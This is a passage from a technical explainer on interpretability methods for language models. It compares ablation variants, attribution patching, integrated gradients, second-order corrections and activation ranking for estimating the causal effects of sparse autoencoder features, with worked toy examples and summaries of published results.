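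**Paired prompts** are the contrast pairs described earlier. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest pairing "The Colosseum is in" with its Italian translation to find where the model represents the language, and with "The Louvre is in" to find how it handles the landmark. To find where the model decides which fact to recall, they compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of". Zero ablation does not separate these effects. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend paired prompts over zero or mean ablation in most situations.

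**Optimal ablation.** An ablation can harm the prediction by removing information that the model needed or by feeding later layers something misleading. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, try to keep the second kind of harm as small as possible. They choose the constant that does the least damage on average over a dataset:

r* = the value of r that minimises E[L(r)]

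effect = E[L(r*)] − E[L(intact)]

L is the model's loss, so here a positive effect means the ablation made the model worse. The search includes zero and the mean, so the optimal effect can't be larger than the effect of zero or mean ablation on the same data. The optimal effect measures how much the loss rises when the feature can no longer vary from prompt to prompt, even if it is fixed at the value that gives the lowest loss.

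This works for a dataset but not for a single prompt. With only one prompt, the constant could be the feature's original activation, which leaves the prediction unchanged, so the effect could never be positive. To explain one prediction, a researcher would first have to find r* on a wider set of prompts and then use it on the prompt of interest.

### States the model never meets

An ablation can also mislead by creating an internal state unlike any that occurred in training. How the later layers respond to such a state may reveal little about how the model normally works. Heimersheim and Nanda note that replacement values from another prompt tend to cause less of this problem than zeros or means, because the model produced them on real text.

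Any replacement value can put the model in an unusual state, even a value that is common for that feature. For example, a feature for the Eiffel Tower is usually zero, but when we set it to zero, the features for Paris, towers and tourism may all still be active. That combination may have been rare in training. Taking the value from a paired prompt causes a milder form of the same problem, because the edited state is a mixture of two prompts.

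The choice can affect whether a component seems to matter. In a small experiment posted on a forum, an independent researcher trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that fires when a word appears for the second time. To find which attention head drives this feature, the researcher ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences with a repeated token.

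| Ablated head | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 clearly appeared to drive the feature. Under mean ablation, the largest change came from head 2, in the opposite direction, and no head appeared to drive the feature. But ablating head 6 reduced a second feature by about 30% with either method.

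The researcher considers the zero-ablation result an artefact because no head ever outputs exactly zero in training. This is plausible, but mean ablation may instead have missed a real effect. The researcher averaged each head's output over the same artificial sequences, all of which contained a repeated token. If head 3 signals the repetition in much the same way every time, its average output still carries that signal, so mean ablation doesn't remove it, even though head 3 does drive the feature. Averaging over ordinary text would help to tell the two explanations apart.

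The experiment also covers only one layer of one model, and its effect sizes come from a single run, although the general pattern held for three SAEs trained from different random starts. It didn't include resampling. The researcher ablated heads, for which zero is a much less typical value than it is for a sparse feature. The experiment is a good reason to try a second replacement value before believing a result, but it doesn't show how often the two methods disagree.

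### Removing a feature and restoring it

All the experiments above start from an intact run and remove something. We can also start from a corrupted run, in which the model no longer predicts the answer, and restore one feature to its original activation. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first approach noising and the second denoising, and stress that the two are not symmetric. Noising tests whether the prediction needs the feature when everything else is intact, while denoising tests whether the feature can bring the prediction back when everything else is corrupted.

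In the five-feature model, take the corrupted run to be the one in which every feature is zero, so that m = 0.

| Feature | Loss when removed from the intact run | Gain when restored to the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 7 | 13 |

The true total of 10 lies between the two sums because removal leaves out the 3 points that C and D supply together, while restoration counts them twice. The pattern would reverse if those points required both features. For example, if the term were C × D / 3, which is also 3 on this prompt, removing either feature would subtract all 3 points, but restoring only one would add nothing.

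In a real model, the first pattern can arise when two components do the same job in parallel, and the second when one component depends on another in an earlier layer. Both patterns are common, so a researcher who runs only one kind of experiment will probably miss something.

Restoring a feature in a late layer can also bring back the answer while the earlier steps remain corrupted, as in the "Nobel Peace" example. In that circuit, restoring two connections recovers the answer, but when Heimersheim and Nanda corrupt everything else, three connections must stay intact to preserve it. Restoration therefore finds a cross-section of the mechanism, and removal is better suited to finding all of its steps.

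### Single-token features against matched controls

Removing almost any active feature changes the output slightly, so an effect is hard to interpret without a comparison. The usual control is to ablate a different feature of similar size at the same place.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features that respond to a single word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". These features are convenient to test because it is obvious which token each one should affect. They ran the models on 4,096 passages of web text, set each feature to zero wherever it was active, and recorded the average change in the logit of the feature's own token. The controls were randomly chosen features from the same SAE that did not respond to a single word. Each control's average activation was within a factor of two of the original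 feature's, and Cho and colleagues measured its effect at the same positions and on the same token.

The tests covered 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of those layers, ablating the single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating the controls, after correction for the number of tests. This is good evidence that strong activation alone doesn't explain the effect.

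The typical effect was tiny, however. In six of the seven combinations, the median drop was between 0.002 and 0.03 logits. A drop of 0.03 lowers the odds of a token by about 3% if the other logits stay the same. In the seventh, Llama-3.1-8B, the median drop was 0.37, which lowers the odds by about 31%. The controls had medians of about 0.001 or less, so even a very small effect could be statistically significant.

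In Gemma-2-2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers lowered the logit 13 to 30 times as much as those in the first quarter, depending on the SAE. The early ablations disturbed the layers after them more than the late ones did, which fits the point above that early components mostly act through later ones.

Some of the effect may also come from how Cho and colleagues selected the features. They chose features whose directions closely matched the vector the model uses to represent the token on input. Subtracting *any* vector similar to that one might lower the token's logit. They checked this by comparing the features with new controls that pointed as nearly as possible in the same direction, and still found a significant difference in eight of nine layers. But in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the new controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features.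 These controls were much less closely aligned with the token than the features were, so a closer match might have narrowed the gap further.

An ablation effect also depends on the SAE that supplied the feature, so a researcher who switches to another SAE has to measure it again. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, two SAEs each had a feature for "al", as in "et al." Removing the feature lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with one SAE and by 2.72 with the other. In layer 1, Cho and colleagues compared SAEs that allowed different numbers of features to be active at once. Ablating a single-token feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.152 with 25 active features and 0.036 with 100, probably because more active features divide the same information into smaller parts. A second type of SAE did not show this trend.

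### Features chosen from the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports much larger effects. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's direction by the unembedding to see which tokens it promotes, which doesn't require running the model on any text. They kept the features whose top tokens formed a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", and tested up to 100 of them in each of 16 layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they took the prompt that activated it most strongly, cut the prompt off at the token where the activation peaked, and set the feature to zero.

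Ablating the selected feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For the controls, the median change was 0.02 to 0.13. Each control was a feature that was active at the same position and had a direction vector of nearly the same length, but had no coherent group of tokens. The selected feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the size of an edit is the activation times the length of the direction vector, and Liu and Deng matched only the length. Each selected feature was at its peak activation, while its control only had to be active, so the control edits may have been much smaller. Second, Liu and Deng measured the logit of the token that the selected feature promotes most, and there was no particular reason to expect the control to affect that token. The KL divergence over the whole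 vocabulary is a fairer measure, and it also differed widely, with medians of 0.02 to 0.38 for the selected features and at most 0.005 for the controls. However, it doesn't correct for the difference in activation.

The two studies are compatible, even though their typical effects differ by a factor of a hundred or more in most of the models. Cho and colleagues averaged over every position where a feature was active, even weakly, while Liu and Deng used only its strongest known example. The same feature could plausibly have a large effect on that example and a negligible average effect. A feature's effect on its strongest example is therefore a poor guide to its effect on an ordinary prompt.

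Both studies also measured the effect on a token chosen to suit the feature, which was often not the token the model would have predicted. Their results show that these features *can* push the output towards a particular word. To show that a feature caused a particular prediction, the researcher has to ablate it on that prompt and measure the logit of the token the model predicted.

Some features may not be tied to a particular output token, because they mainly affect where the next layer's attention heads attend. Liu and Deng used the weights to identify such features, then ablated them and compared the relevant head's attention pattern before and after. The median KL divergence between the two patterns was 0.01 to 0.25, compared with less than 0.002 for controls with direction vectors of similar length. In their first experiment, they had cut the prompt at the feature's peak. For features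 that attract attention from later tokens, they had to keep the rest of the prompt, because the effect appears only in how those tokens attend to the peak.

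## Estimating every feature's effect from gradients

Ablation requires one run of the model per feature, and an SAE can have millions of features. Attribution estimates all of their effects from a single backward pass through the model. It computes the slope of the output measure with respect to each feature's activation on the original prompt, and assumes that this slope stays the same as the activation changes to its replacement value.

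### The first-order estimate

Setting feature i to the replacement value r changes the internal state from x to x + (r − fᵢ)vᵢ. Let g be the gradient of m at x, meaning the vector of rates at which m changes with each coordinate of x. A first-order Taylor expansion treats m as a straight line near x:

m(x + (r − fᵢ)vᵢ) ≈ m(x) + (r − fᵢ)(g · vᵢ)

The ablation effect is the original value minus the ablated one, so its estimate is

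attribution of feature i = (g · vᵢ)(fᵢ − r)

The first factor is the feature's sensitivity, and the second is the distance from the replacement value to the actual activation.

In the two-number example from the ablation procedure, the features had directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and activations 3 and 2. Suppose g is (0.5, 1). The sensitivities are then 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.1. With a replacement value of zero, the attributions are 1.5 and 2.2.

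The gradient g is the same for every feature, so after one forward and one backward pass, scoring each feature takes only a dot product and a multiplication. This matters for an SAE with about 2 million features, the size Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use. The backward pass also produces the gradient at every layer and token position it passes through, so a researcher can score features at all of them. Taking replacement values from a paired prompt requires one more forward pass.

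The intervention sets the SAE encoder's output activations, so estimating its effect doesn't require a gradient through the encoder. The calculation therefore works even if the encoder has a sharp threshold.

Neel Nanda introduced this estimate for model components and called it attribution patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy applied it to the connections between components in 2023, and Marks and colleagues then used it for SAE features and error terms.

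Some papers use a different quantity for the activation. Instead of the encoder's output, Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the projection of the whole state onto the feature's direction, minus the average projection over many prompts. This estimates the effect of subtracting the projection, not of zeroing the feature's activation. In the two-number example, the full state, including the error term, is (4, 3), so its projection onto the second feature's direction is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. The attribution from zero is 4.8 × 1.1, or about 5.3, rather than 2.2. The projection can also give a nonzero score to a feature whose encoder activation is zero.

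A feature's average attribution over several prompts is calculated by multiplying its activation by its sensitivity on each prompt, then averaging the products. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 and a sensitivity of 1 on half of the prompts, and both are zero on the rest. Its average attribution is 2, but multiplying its average activation by its average sensitivity gives only 1. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) split average attributions into the product of the averages and a remainder. The remainder was the larger part for 17% to 52% of the feature-task pairs they tested, depending on the model.

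### Why the gradient alone is not enough

Ranking features by sensitivity alone finds features that could change the output, including ones that are off. If the five-feature model had a sixth feature, F, with a term 5F and an activation of zero, F would have the highest sensitivity. But its attribution from a baseline of zero would be zero, because it contributes nothing on this prompt.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using the gradient to find features to steer with, and attribution to find features that caused a completion. F might be an excellent feature for steering.

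Inactive features drop out of the attribution ranking only when the replacement value is zero. If F is inactive on this prompt but averages 0.3 on others, and the researcher uses that average as the replacement value, F's attribution is 5 × (0 − 0.3) = −1.5. This correctly estimates that raising F to its average would raise m by 1.5. Whether F's absence should count as a cause of the prediction depends on what the researcher is asking.

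For the original five features, the sensitivities are 0.1 for A, 2 for B, and zero for C, D and E. Multiplying by the activations gives attributions of 1, 4, 0, 0 and 0. The zeros for C and D match their ablation effects, but E's ablation effect is 2. E's activation is 4, and its term reached its ceiling at 2, so a small change in E has no effect even though removing E does.

### Where the straight line fails

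**Saturated attention.** Suppose an attention head applies a softmax to its scores for two tokens, 8 and 0, giving the first token a weight of 0.9997. If one feature supplies all 8 points, removing it lowers the weight to 0.5, an effect of 0.50. But the softmax is almost flat at a score of 8, so the attribution is only 0.003. With a score of 1 instead, the attribution would be 0.20 and the true effect 0.23.

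**Normalisation.** Many models divide the residual stream vector by its root mean square before each attention layer and MLP. Suppose the vector is (4, 3) and one feature supplies the entire first coordinate. That coordinate is 1.13 after the division, so removing the feature lowers it by 1.13, but the attribution is only 0.41. The gradient is small because increasing the coordinate also increases the root mean square. The error almost disappears when the feature is a small part of the vector. If the vector is (1, 10), the attribution is 0.139 and the true effect is 0.141.

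**Early layers.** Marks and colleagues found that attribution accurately estimated the effects of most SAE features and error terms in Pythia-70M, but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. A change in an early layer passes through more nonlinear steps before it reaches the output. Normalisation may also contribute, since a single feature can make up more of the residual stream before later layers add to it.

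**Large edits.** The straight line matches m at the original activation and usually gets further from m as the edit grows. For small edits, the error typically grows with the square of the edit's size, so doubling the edit doubles the attribution but roughly quadruples the error.

**KL divergence.** Attribution from the original run doesn't work at all if the output measure is the KL divergence between the original and ablated predictions. The divergence is zero before the edit and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero for every feature. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, uses the second-order approximation instead:

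KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

Here δ is the change in the internal state, and G is a matrix that describes how strongly the predicted distribution responds to changes in each direction. Across 99 small edits in 11 models, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The ordinary first-order formula works only with a measure whose slope at the starting point is not zero, such as the logit difference.

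### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients measures the slope at several points between the replacement value and the actual activation, and uses the average:

integrated gradients of feature i = (fᵢ − r) × (1/N) Σₖ (gₖ · vᵢ)

Here gₖ is the gradient at the k-th of N points along the path. The result depends on what else moves along that path.

If only feature i moves and everything else keeps its original value, the result approaches the exact ablation effect as N grows, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change (the fundamental theorem of calculus). But there is little reason to do this in practice, since a single ablation gives the exact effect with less computation.

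We can use the same runs for many features by moving them together. Marks and colleagues do this for features that don't depend on one another, such as those at one layer. In the five-feature model, we can move all five from zero to their actual activations at the same rate.

| Feature | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients, one feature at a time | Integrated gradients, all together |
|---|---|---|---|
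| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 7 | 10 |

C and D jointly reach their ceiling halfway along the path. Each has a slope of 1 until then and 0 afterwards, so its average slope is 0.5. Multiplying that by its activation of 3 gives 1.5 for each. E also reaches its ceiling halfway, so it gets 0.5 × 4 = 2.

The joint scores sum to the full output of 10, so they are useful as shares of the prediction. But they no longer estimate the effect of ablating a single feature. For example, C has a score of 1.5, although ablating it alone still has no effect.

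**The number of steps.** Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both use 10 steps. With too few steps, the result depends on where the points fall. Marks and colleagues include the replacement value but not the actual activation, while Arora and colleagues do the reverse. In the five-feature model with 5 steps, the first choice gives a total of 11 and the second gives 9. Both totals approach 10 as the number of steps increases.

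The formula in Marks and colleagues' paper adds up the gradients without dividing by the number of steps. Taken literally, it would give E a score of 20 instead of 2. The missing division doesn't change the ranking if every feature gets the same number of steps, but it means the scores can't be compared with ablation effects. The formula in Arora and colleagues' paper averages the gradients.

**EAP-IG.** In 2024, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which combines integrated gradients with attribution for the connections between components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a version that moves all components' activations from one prompt's values to the other's at the same time, so each step needs only one forward and one backward pass for the whole model. Another version moves the input embeddings,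 and the model recomputes everything else.

Because all the components move together, each score mixes a component's own effect with its interactions with the others, as in the scores for C and D. Zhang and Wang therefore treat EAP-IG as measuring something different, and use the version that moves one component at a time as their benchmark for accuracy.

### Changing how the gradient is calculated

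**AtP\*.** Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues designed AtP* in 2024 to find components that ordinary attribution patching misses. It makes two changes.

The first is a correction for attention. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly after a change to a query or key (the vectors from which a head calculates its scores), instead of using the gradient of the softmax. It uses the gradient only for the steps after that. In the example above, this would find the full drop in weight from 0.9997 to 0.5. The correction doesn't directly solve the problem for a residual stream feature that influences the queries and keys of many later heads.

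The second change, GradDrop, addresses cancellation, where a component raises the output through one route and lowers it through another by almost the same amount. A small error in the estimate for either route can then hide the component's effect. GradDrop repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This average is less likely to be close to zero by accident, but it doesn't show whether the component helped or hurt the answer.

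Zhang and Wang tested AtP* on the attention heads of Pythia-410M, using 20 prompts. Its relative error was 2.9%, compared with 4.4% for ordinary attribution patching. They had no official code, so they wrote their own version. They also describe GradDrop differently from the original method, as suppressing gradients from components whose activation moves into a different region of a nonlinearity. Their result may therefore not reflect the original method's accuracy.

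**RelP.** Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari, Eberle and colleagues published in 2025, needs only one backward pass. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats parts of the model as constants when it calculates the gradient. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method at the same time, use these rules for Llama 3:

- In normalisation, the divisor is a constant.
- In attention, the attention weights are constants.
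- In the MLP's nonlinearity, which multiplies its input by a gate between 0 and 1, the gate is a constant.
- Where the model multiplies two computed values, each gets half of the usual gradient.

RelP's rule for the gate can correct a serious error in ordinary attribution. At an input of −1.28, the nonlinearity outputs −0.28, but its slope is almost exactly zero, so ordinary attribution gives the input a score of about zero. RelP multiplies the input by the gate's value of 0.22 and gets −0.28, which is the exact effect of setting the input to zero.

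The half rule keeps the scores from adding up to more than the output. If a model multiplies 2 by 3, the output is 6, but gradient times value gives each number a score of 6, which adds up to 12. RelP gives each number 3. This is a reasonable way to divide up the output, but setting either number to zero would reduce the output by 6, so the half rule moves the scores further from the ablation effects.

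Freezing the attention weights also has a cost. Some features mainly change where later heads attend, and RelP gives them no credit for this.

Arora and colleagues evaluated RelP by the sets of features it selected on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 MLP neurons selected with RelP were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and RelP's sets were better than those from integrated gradients in almost all settings. The gain over integrated gradients was small for SAEs trained on MLP outputs and zero for SAEs trained on the residual stream. This is good evidence that RelP selects useful neurons, but it doesn't show that its scores are closer to ablation effects.

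### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang add the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a single feature, the estimate becomes

effect ≈ (g · vᵢ)(fᵢ − r) − ½(fᵢ − r)² vᵢᵀHvᵢ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of m with respect to x, which describes how the gradient changes as x changes. The full matrix would be enormous, but a second backward pass can calculate its product with one vector without building it. A multi-step version divides the edit into K equal parts and applies the correction to each. In theory, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

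Zhang and Wang speed this up by calculating the product for all components at once and taking the part that belongs to each one. That part also includes the component's interactions with the others, which the formula above excludes. Isolating the correction for one feature requires a separate product for that feature.

They compared each method with exact interventions on attention heads, using the log-probability of the correct token as the output measure. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Integrated gradients here varies one head at a time.

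| Model and task | Attribution | Second-order, 1 step | Second-order, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

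The correction worked very well for indirect objects in GPT-2 and Llama. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to edits too large for the expansion to be accurate. Using five steps removed most of the added error.

The remaining errors on Pythia and on the factual prompts are harder to explain. Integrated gradients for one head at a time should converge to the exact effect as the number of steps grows. But on Pythia the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35, so too few steps can't be the main cause. The estimates and the exact interventions may have differed in other ways, such as numerical precision or how they handled token positions. I therefore wouldn't attribute the 40% to 60% errors on factual prompts to the straight-line assumption alone.

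The same calculation can flag individual components whose estimates may be unreliable. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the second-order correction divided by the size of the first-order estimate. A score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

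The score is useful for screening but produces many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose error was above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large.

A second-order correction also misses an effect that appears only beyond a flat region. Feature E has zero slope and zero curvature at its actual activation, so its corrected score is still zero.

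| Example | True effect | Attribution | Second-order, 1 step | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, score of 8 | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Normalisation, the feature's own coordinate | 1.13 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Normalisation, the other coordinate | −0.57 | −0.54 | −0.79 | 0 |

In the last row, removing the feature makes the divisor smaller, which raises the other coordinate from 0.85 to 1.41. Ordinary attribution is the most accurate of the three methods here, so no single repair is best in all three cases. The second-order correction overshoots, and RelP misses the effect completely because it treats the divisor as a constant.

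The newest proposal is *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026). For a given prompt, it measures the exact effects of 256 MLP neurons per layer and uses the errors in those neurons' attributions to correct the attributions of the rest. The paper mainly compares this method with a simpler one that uses the same computation to measure the neurons with the largest attributions and leaves the others uncorrected. In the five-feature model, the simpler method would confirm B but never test E.

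### How closely attribution matches ablation

Zhang and Wang's median errors differ widely between kinds of component. These medians cover all the components Zhang and Wang sampled, so they aren't comparable with the errors given above for the top five heads.

| Component | Error of attribution | Error after second-order correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| MLP neurons, after the nonlinearity | 4–6% | 4–6% |
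| MLP neurons, before the nonlinearity | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 42–45% | 14% |

Removing one SAE feature changes much less of the state than replacing the whole residual stream vector, so its error should usually be smaller.

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the rest of the network, not from the component's own nonlinearity. Their results for attention heads are consistent with this, but their results for neurons are not. A neuron's activations before and after its nonlinearity affect the output through the same later layers, yet the error is much larger for the activation before it. This suggests that the neuron's own nonlinearity causes most of that error.

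They also tested a correction based only on the curvature of the neuron's nonlinearity, and it produced errors above 750%. But their formula leaves out how strongly the neuron's output affects m, so the correction's failure is only weak evidence that local curvature is unimportant.

Marks and colleagues found that attribution underestimates effects in early layers, but this doesn't seem to hold in general. Zhang and Wang estimated how quickly the curvature changes along an edit, which limits how well a second-order correction can work. In GPT-2, this rate was highest in the first layer and fell steadily towards the last, but Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend. On indirect objects in Pythia-410M, the largest errors were in layers 11 to 15 of 24, which also contribute most to that task, so researchers can't assume that attribution is accurate in the middle of a model.

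The replacement value also affects the error, but not in a consistent direction. For indirect objects in GPT-2, replacing activations with zero gave a median error of 13.2%, and replacing them with activations from another prompt gave 4.9%. In Pythia-410M, the corresponding errors were 9.4% and 13.3%.

Guo and colleagues ran the most recent direct test on SAE features. In each of four models, they used one SAE at a middle layer and set single features to zero at every token position except the first. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations for each task.

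| Model | Average error of attribution | Correlation with the ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.026 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.097 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.082 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.009 | 0.97 |

Attribution predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, but it predicted its size much less accurately on the two Gemma models. Templeton and colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.8 on Claude 3 Sonnet.

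Attribution can identify when a large change to a model's internal state will have little effect on its output, as in one example from Gemma-2-9B. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Removing one feature raised this to 40.3%, a change of 0.201 standard deviations, against a gradient estimate of 0.224. Removing another feature changed the internal state four times as much but moved the output by only 0.015, close to the estimate of 0.012. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the method but adds little evidence for it.

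Guo and colleagues tested how well the linear approximation holds for edits of different sizes by adding and subtracting multiples of a feature's direction at the last token. They compared the attribution with half the difference between the two results, scaled to the size of the edit. For very small edits, the attribution almost exactly matched this measured effect. When the edit was as large as the feature's maximum activation, they differed by more than half of the attribution for 4% to 24% of the feature-task pairs, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, that share rose to 65% to 74%.

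Setting a feature to zero never changes it by more than its maximum activation, so most single-feature ablations should fall in the range where attribution is still useful. But this test is easier than an ablation because adding and subtracting the same amount cancels the second-order error, which is usually the largest part of the total error. An ablation moves the activation in only one direction, so the second-order error remains.

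## What ranking by activation finds and what it misses

Activation ranking orders features by activation alone, while attribution multiplies each feature's activation by the output measure's sensitivity to that feature. Activation ranking takes very little compute because it needs only one forward pass, with no gradient or output measure. Its main weakness is that, without an output measure, it ranks the features on a prompt the same way whether we want to know why the model prefers "Sacramento" to "Albany" or why it names a city at all.

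Suppose feature 1 is more active than feature 2, and the replacement value is zero. Feature 1 also has the larger attribution, ignoring signs, if

f₁ / f₂ > |s₂| / |s₁|

where f is the activation and s the sensitivity. Activation ranking therefore works when features differ more in activation than in sensitivity. For A and B in the five-feature model, the first ratio is 5 and the second is 20, so activation puts them in the wrong order.

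### Two prompts on Claude 3 Sonnet

In an early comparison on a large model, Templeton and colleagues (2024) ablated every active feature on a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These are close to the steps a person would take to reach "Sacramento".

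Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the largest attributions. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation, the California feature 97th, and a feature for Los Angeles area codes 162nd.

Three out of ten is still better than chance. At least 162 features were active on the prompt, so ten picked at random would include fewer than one of the top ten on average. Activation carries some information about a feature's effect, but the Lakers feature ranks only 70th by activation.

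In the second prompt, John says he wants to be alone right now, and the text continues "John feels". The output measure was the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy". The top two features by both ablation and attribution were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

The features with the highest average activation included several that fire on the marker at the start of the text. With those excluded, the feature for wanting to be alone again ranked first, followed by features for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". These last two represent the prompt's wording, whereas the sadness feature is a step towards the answer.

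Averaging may explain part of this failure. The sadness feature was active on "John feels", at the end of the prompt, so averaging over all the tokens lowers its score. Ranking features by their activation at the last token might have worked better.

Two prompts are weak evidence for a general claim, and Templeton and colleagues chose the Bryant prompt partly because it worked well. The poor result for activation is more informative than the good result for attribution, which is unsurprising because attribution estimates the ablation effect. Attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8 in these case studies.

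The five-feature model shows how such errors affect the output when we use a ranking to choose a set of features. The table gives the output that remains, out of 10, when we zero every feature outside the set.

| Features kept | Most active | Largest ablation effects | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 1 | B: 4 | B: 4 |
| 2 | A, E: 3 | B, E: 6 | B, C: 7 |
| 3 | A, E, C: 6 | B, E, A: 7 | B, C, E: 9 |

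Keeping only the two most active features preserves 3 of the 10 points. Activation ranking does badly because B supplies 4 points but is the least active feature. Keeping the top two by attribution, B and A, preserves 5 points, and keeping the two with the largest ablation effects preserves 6. Ablation still doesn't find the best pair, because removing C alone has no effect when D can replace it.

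### A direct test on question answering

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, tested raw activation over a whole dataset. They used an SAE on layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B Instruct and gave the model passages with questions about them, keeping only questions it answered correctly. For each question, they scored every feature by its activation times its gradient, averaged over the input tokens. This method, which they call GradSAE, is ordinary attribution with a replacement value of zero. They compared it with scoring features by average activation alone.

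They then set the top features to zero at every token and counted how often the model still gave exactly the right answer.

| Features set to zero | Chosen by activation | Chosen by attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Half as many as are active at the last token | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Removing ten features chosen by attribution did more damage than removing the much larger set of highly active features in the last row.

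Removing the lowest-ranked features under either method left at least 98% of the answers correct, even for the largest sets. This suggests that the SAE's reconstruction error caused little of the damage in the table.

The test has two limits. First, Shu and colleagues considered only features with a positive attribution, meaning those they estimated to support the answer. The most active features may include some that opposed it, and removing those would partly offset the damage from removing the others. Second, an exact match fails whenever the answer changes at all, so the test doesn't show whether a feature represented that particular answer or was needed to write any sensible answer.

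In a second experiment, Shu and colleagues removed the top features for one question and inserted the top features for another question about the same passage. If those features carried the answer, the model should now answer the second question. With ten features, it did so in 8.0% of cases when they were chosen by attribution and in 4.6% when they were chosen by activation. Attribution was better again, but both rates are low, so the chosen features probably carried only a small part of the answer.

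Shu and colleagues describe the problem as a reliance on input-side evidence, meaning the texts that activate a feature. These texts show what the feature responds to, while output-side evidence shows which predictions change when the feature changes. A feature can have a clear meaning on the input side but almost no effect on the output. Guo and colleagues cite Shu and colleagues' paper and *SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features* by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) for the finding that the two kinds of evidence rarely match.

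### Why observed activations can't settle the question

Other observational methods might work better than ranking by raw activation. For example, we could look for features that are more active on prompts where the model gives the answer a high probability. But Guo and colleagues prove that no method based on observation alone can determine the effect of an intervention in general.

Suppose we record the model's internal states and outputs on some prompts. Let F(x) be the output as a function of the internal state x, and let x₁ be one of the recorded states. Choose a direction ζ that is perpendicular to every difference between the recorded states, and define a second function:

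F′(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

The added term is zero for every recorded state, so F and F′ give the same outputs on all of the prompts. Any score computed from the recorded activations and outputs is therefore the same for both. But if we edit the state by δ, the effects differ by ζ · δ. If δ isn't a linear combination of the recorded differences, we can choose ζ to make ζ · δ any number, positive or negative, so the observations are compatible with any effect.

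In a simple case from the paper, an internal state has two coordinates that are equal on every prompt, and the output is the second coordinate. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, with a regression slope of 1, but changing it alone does not change the output.

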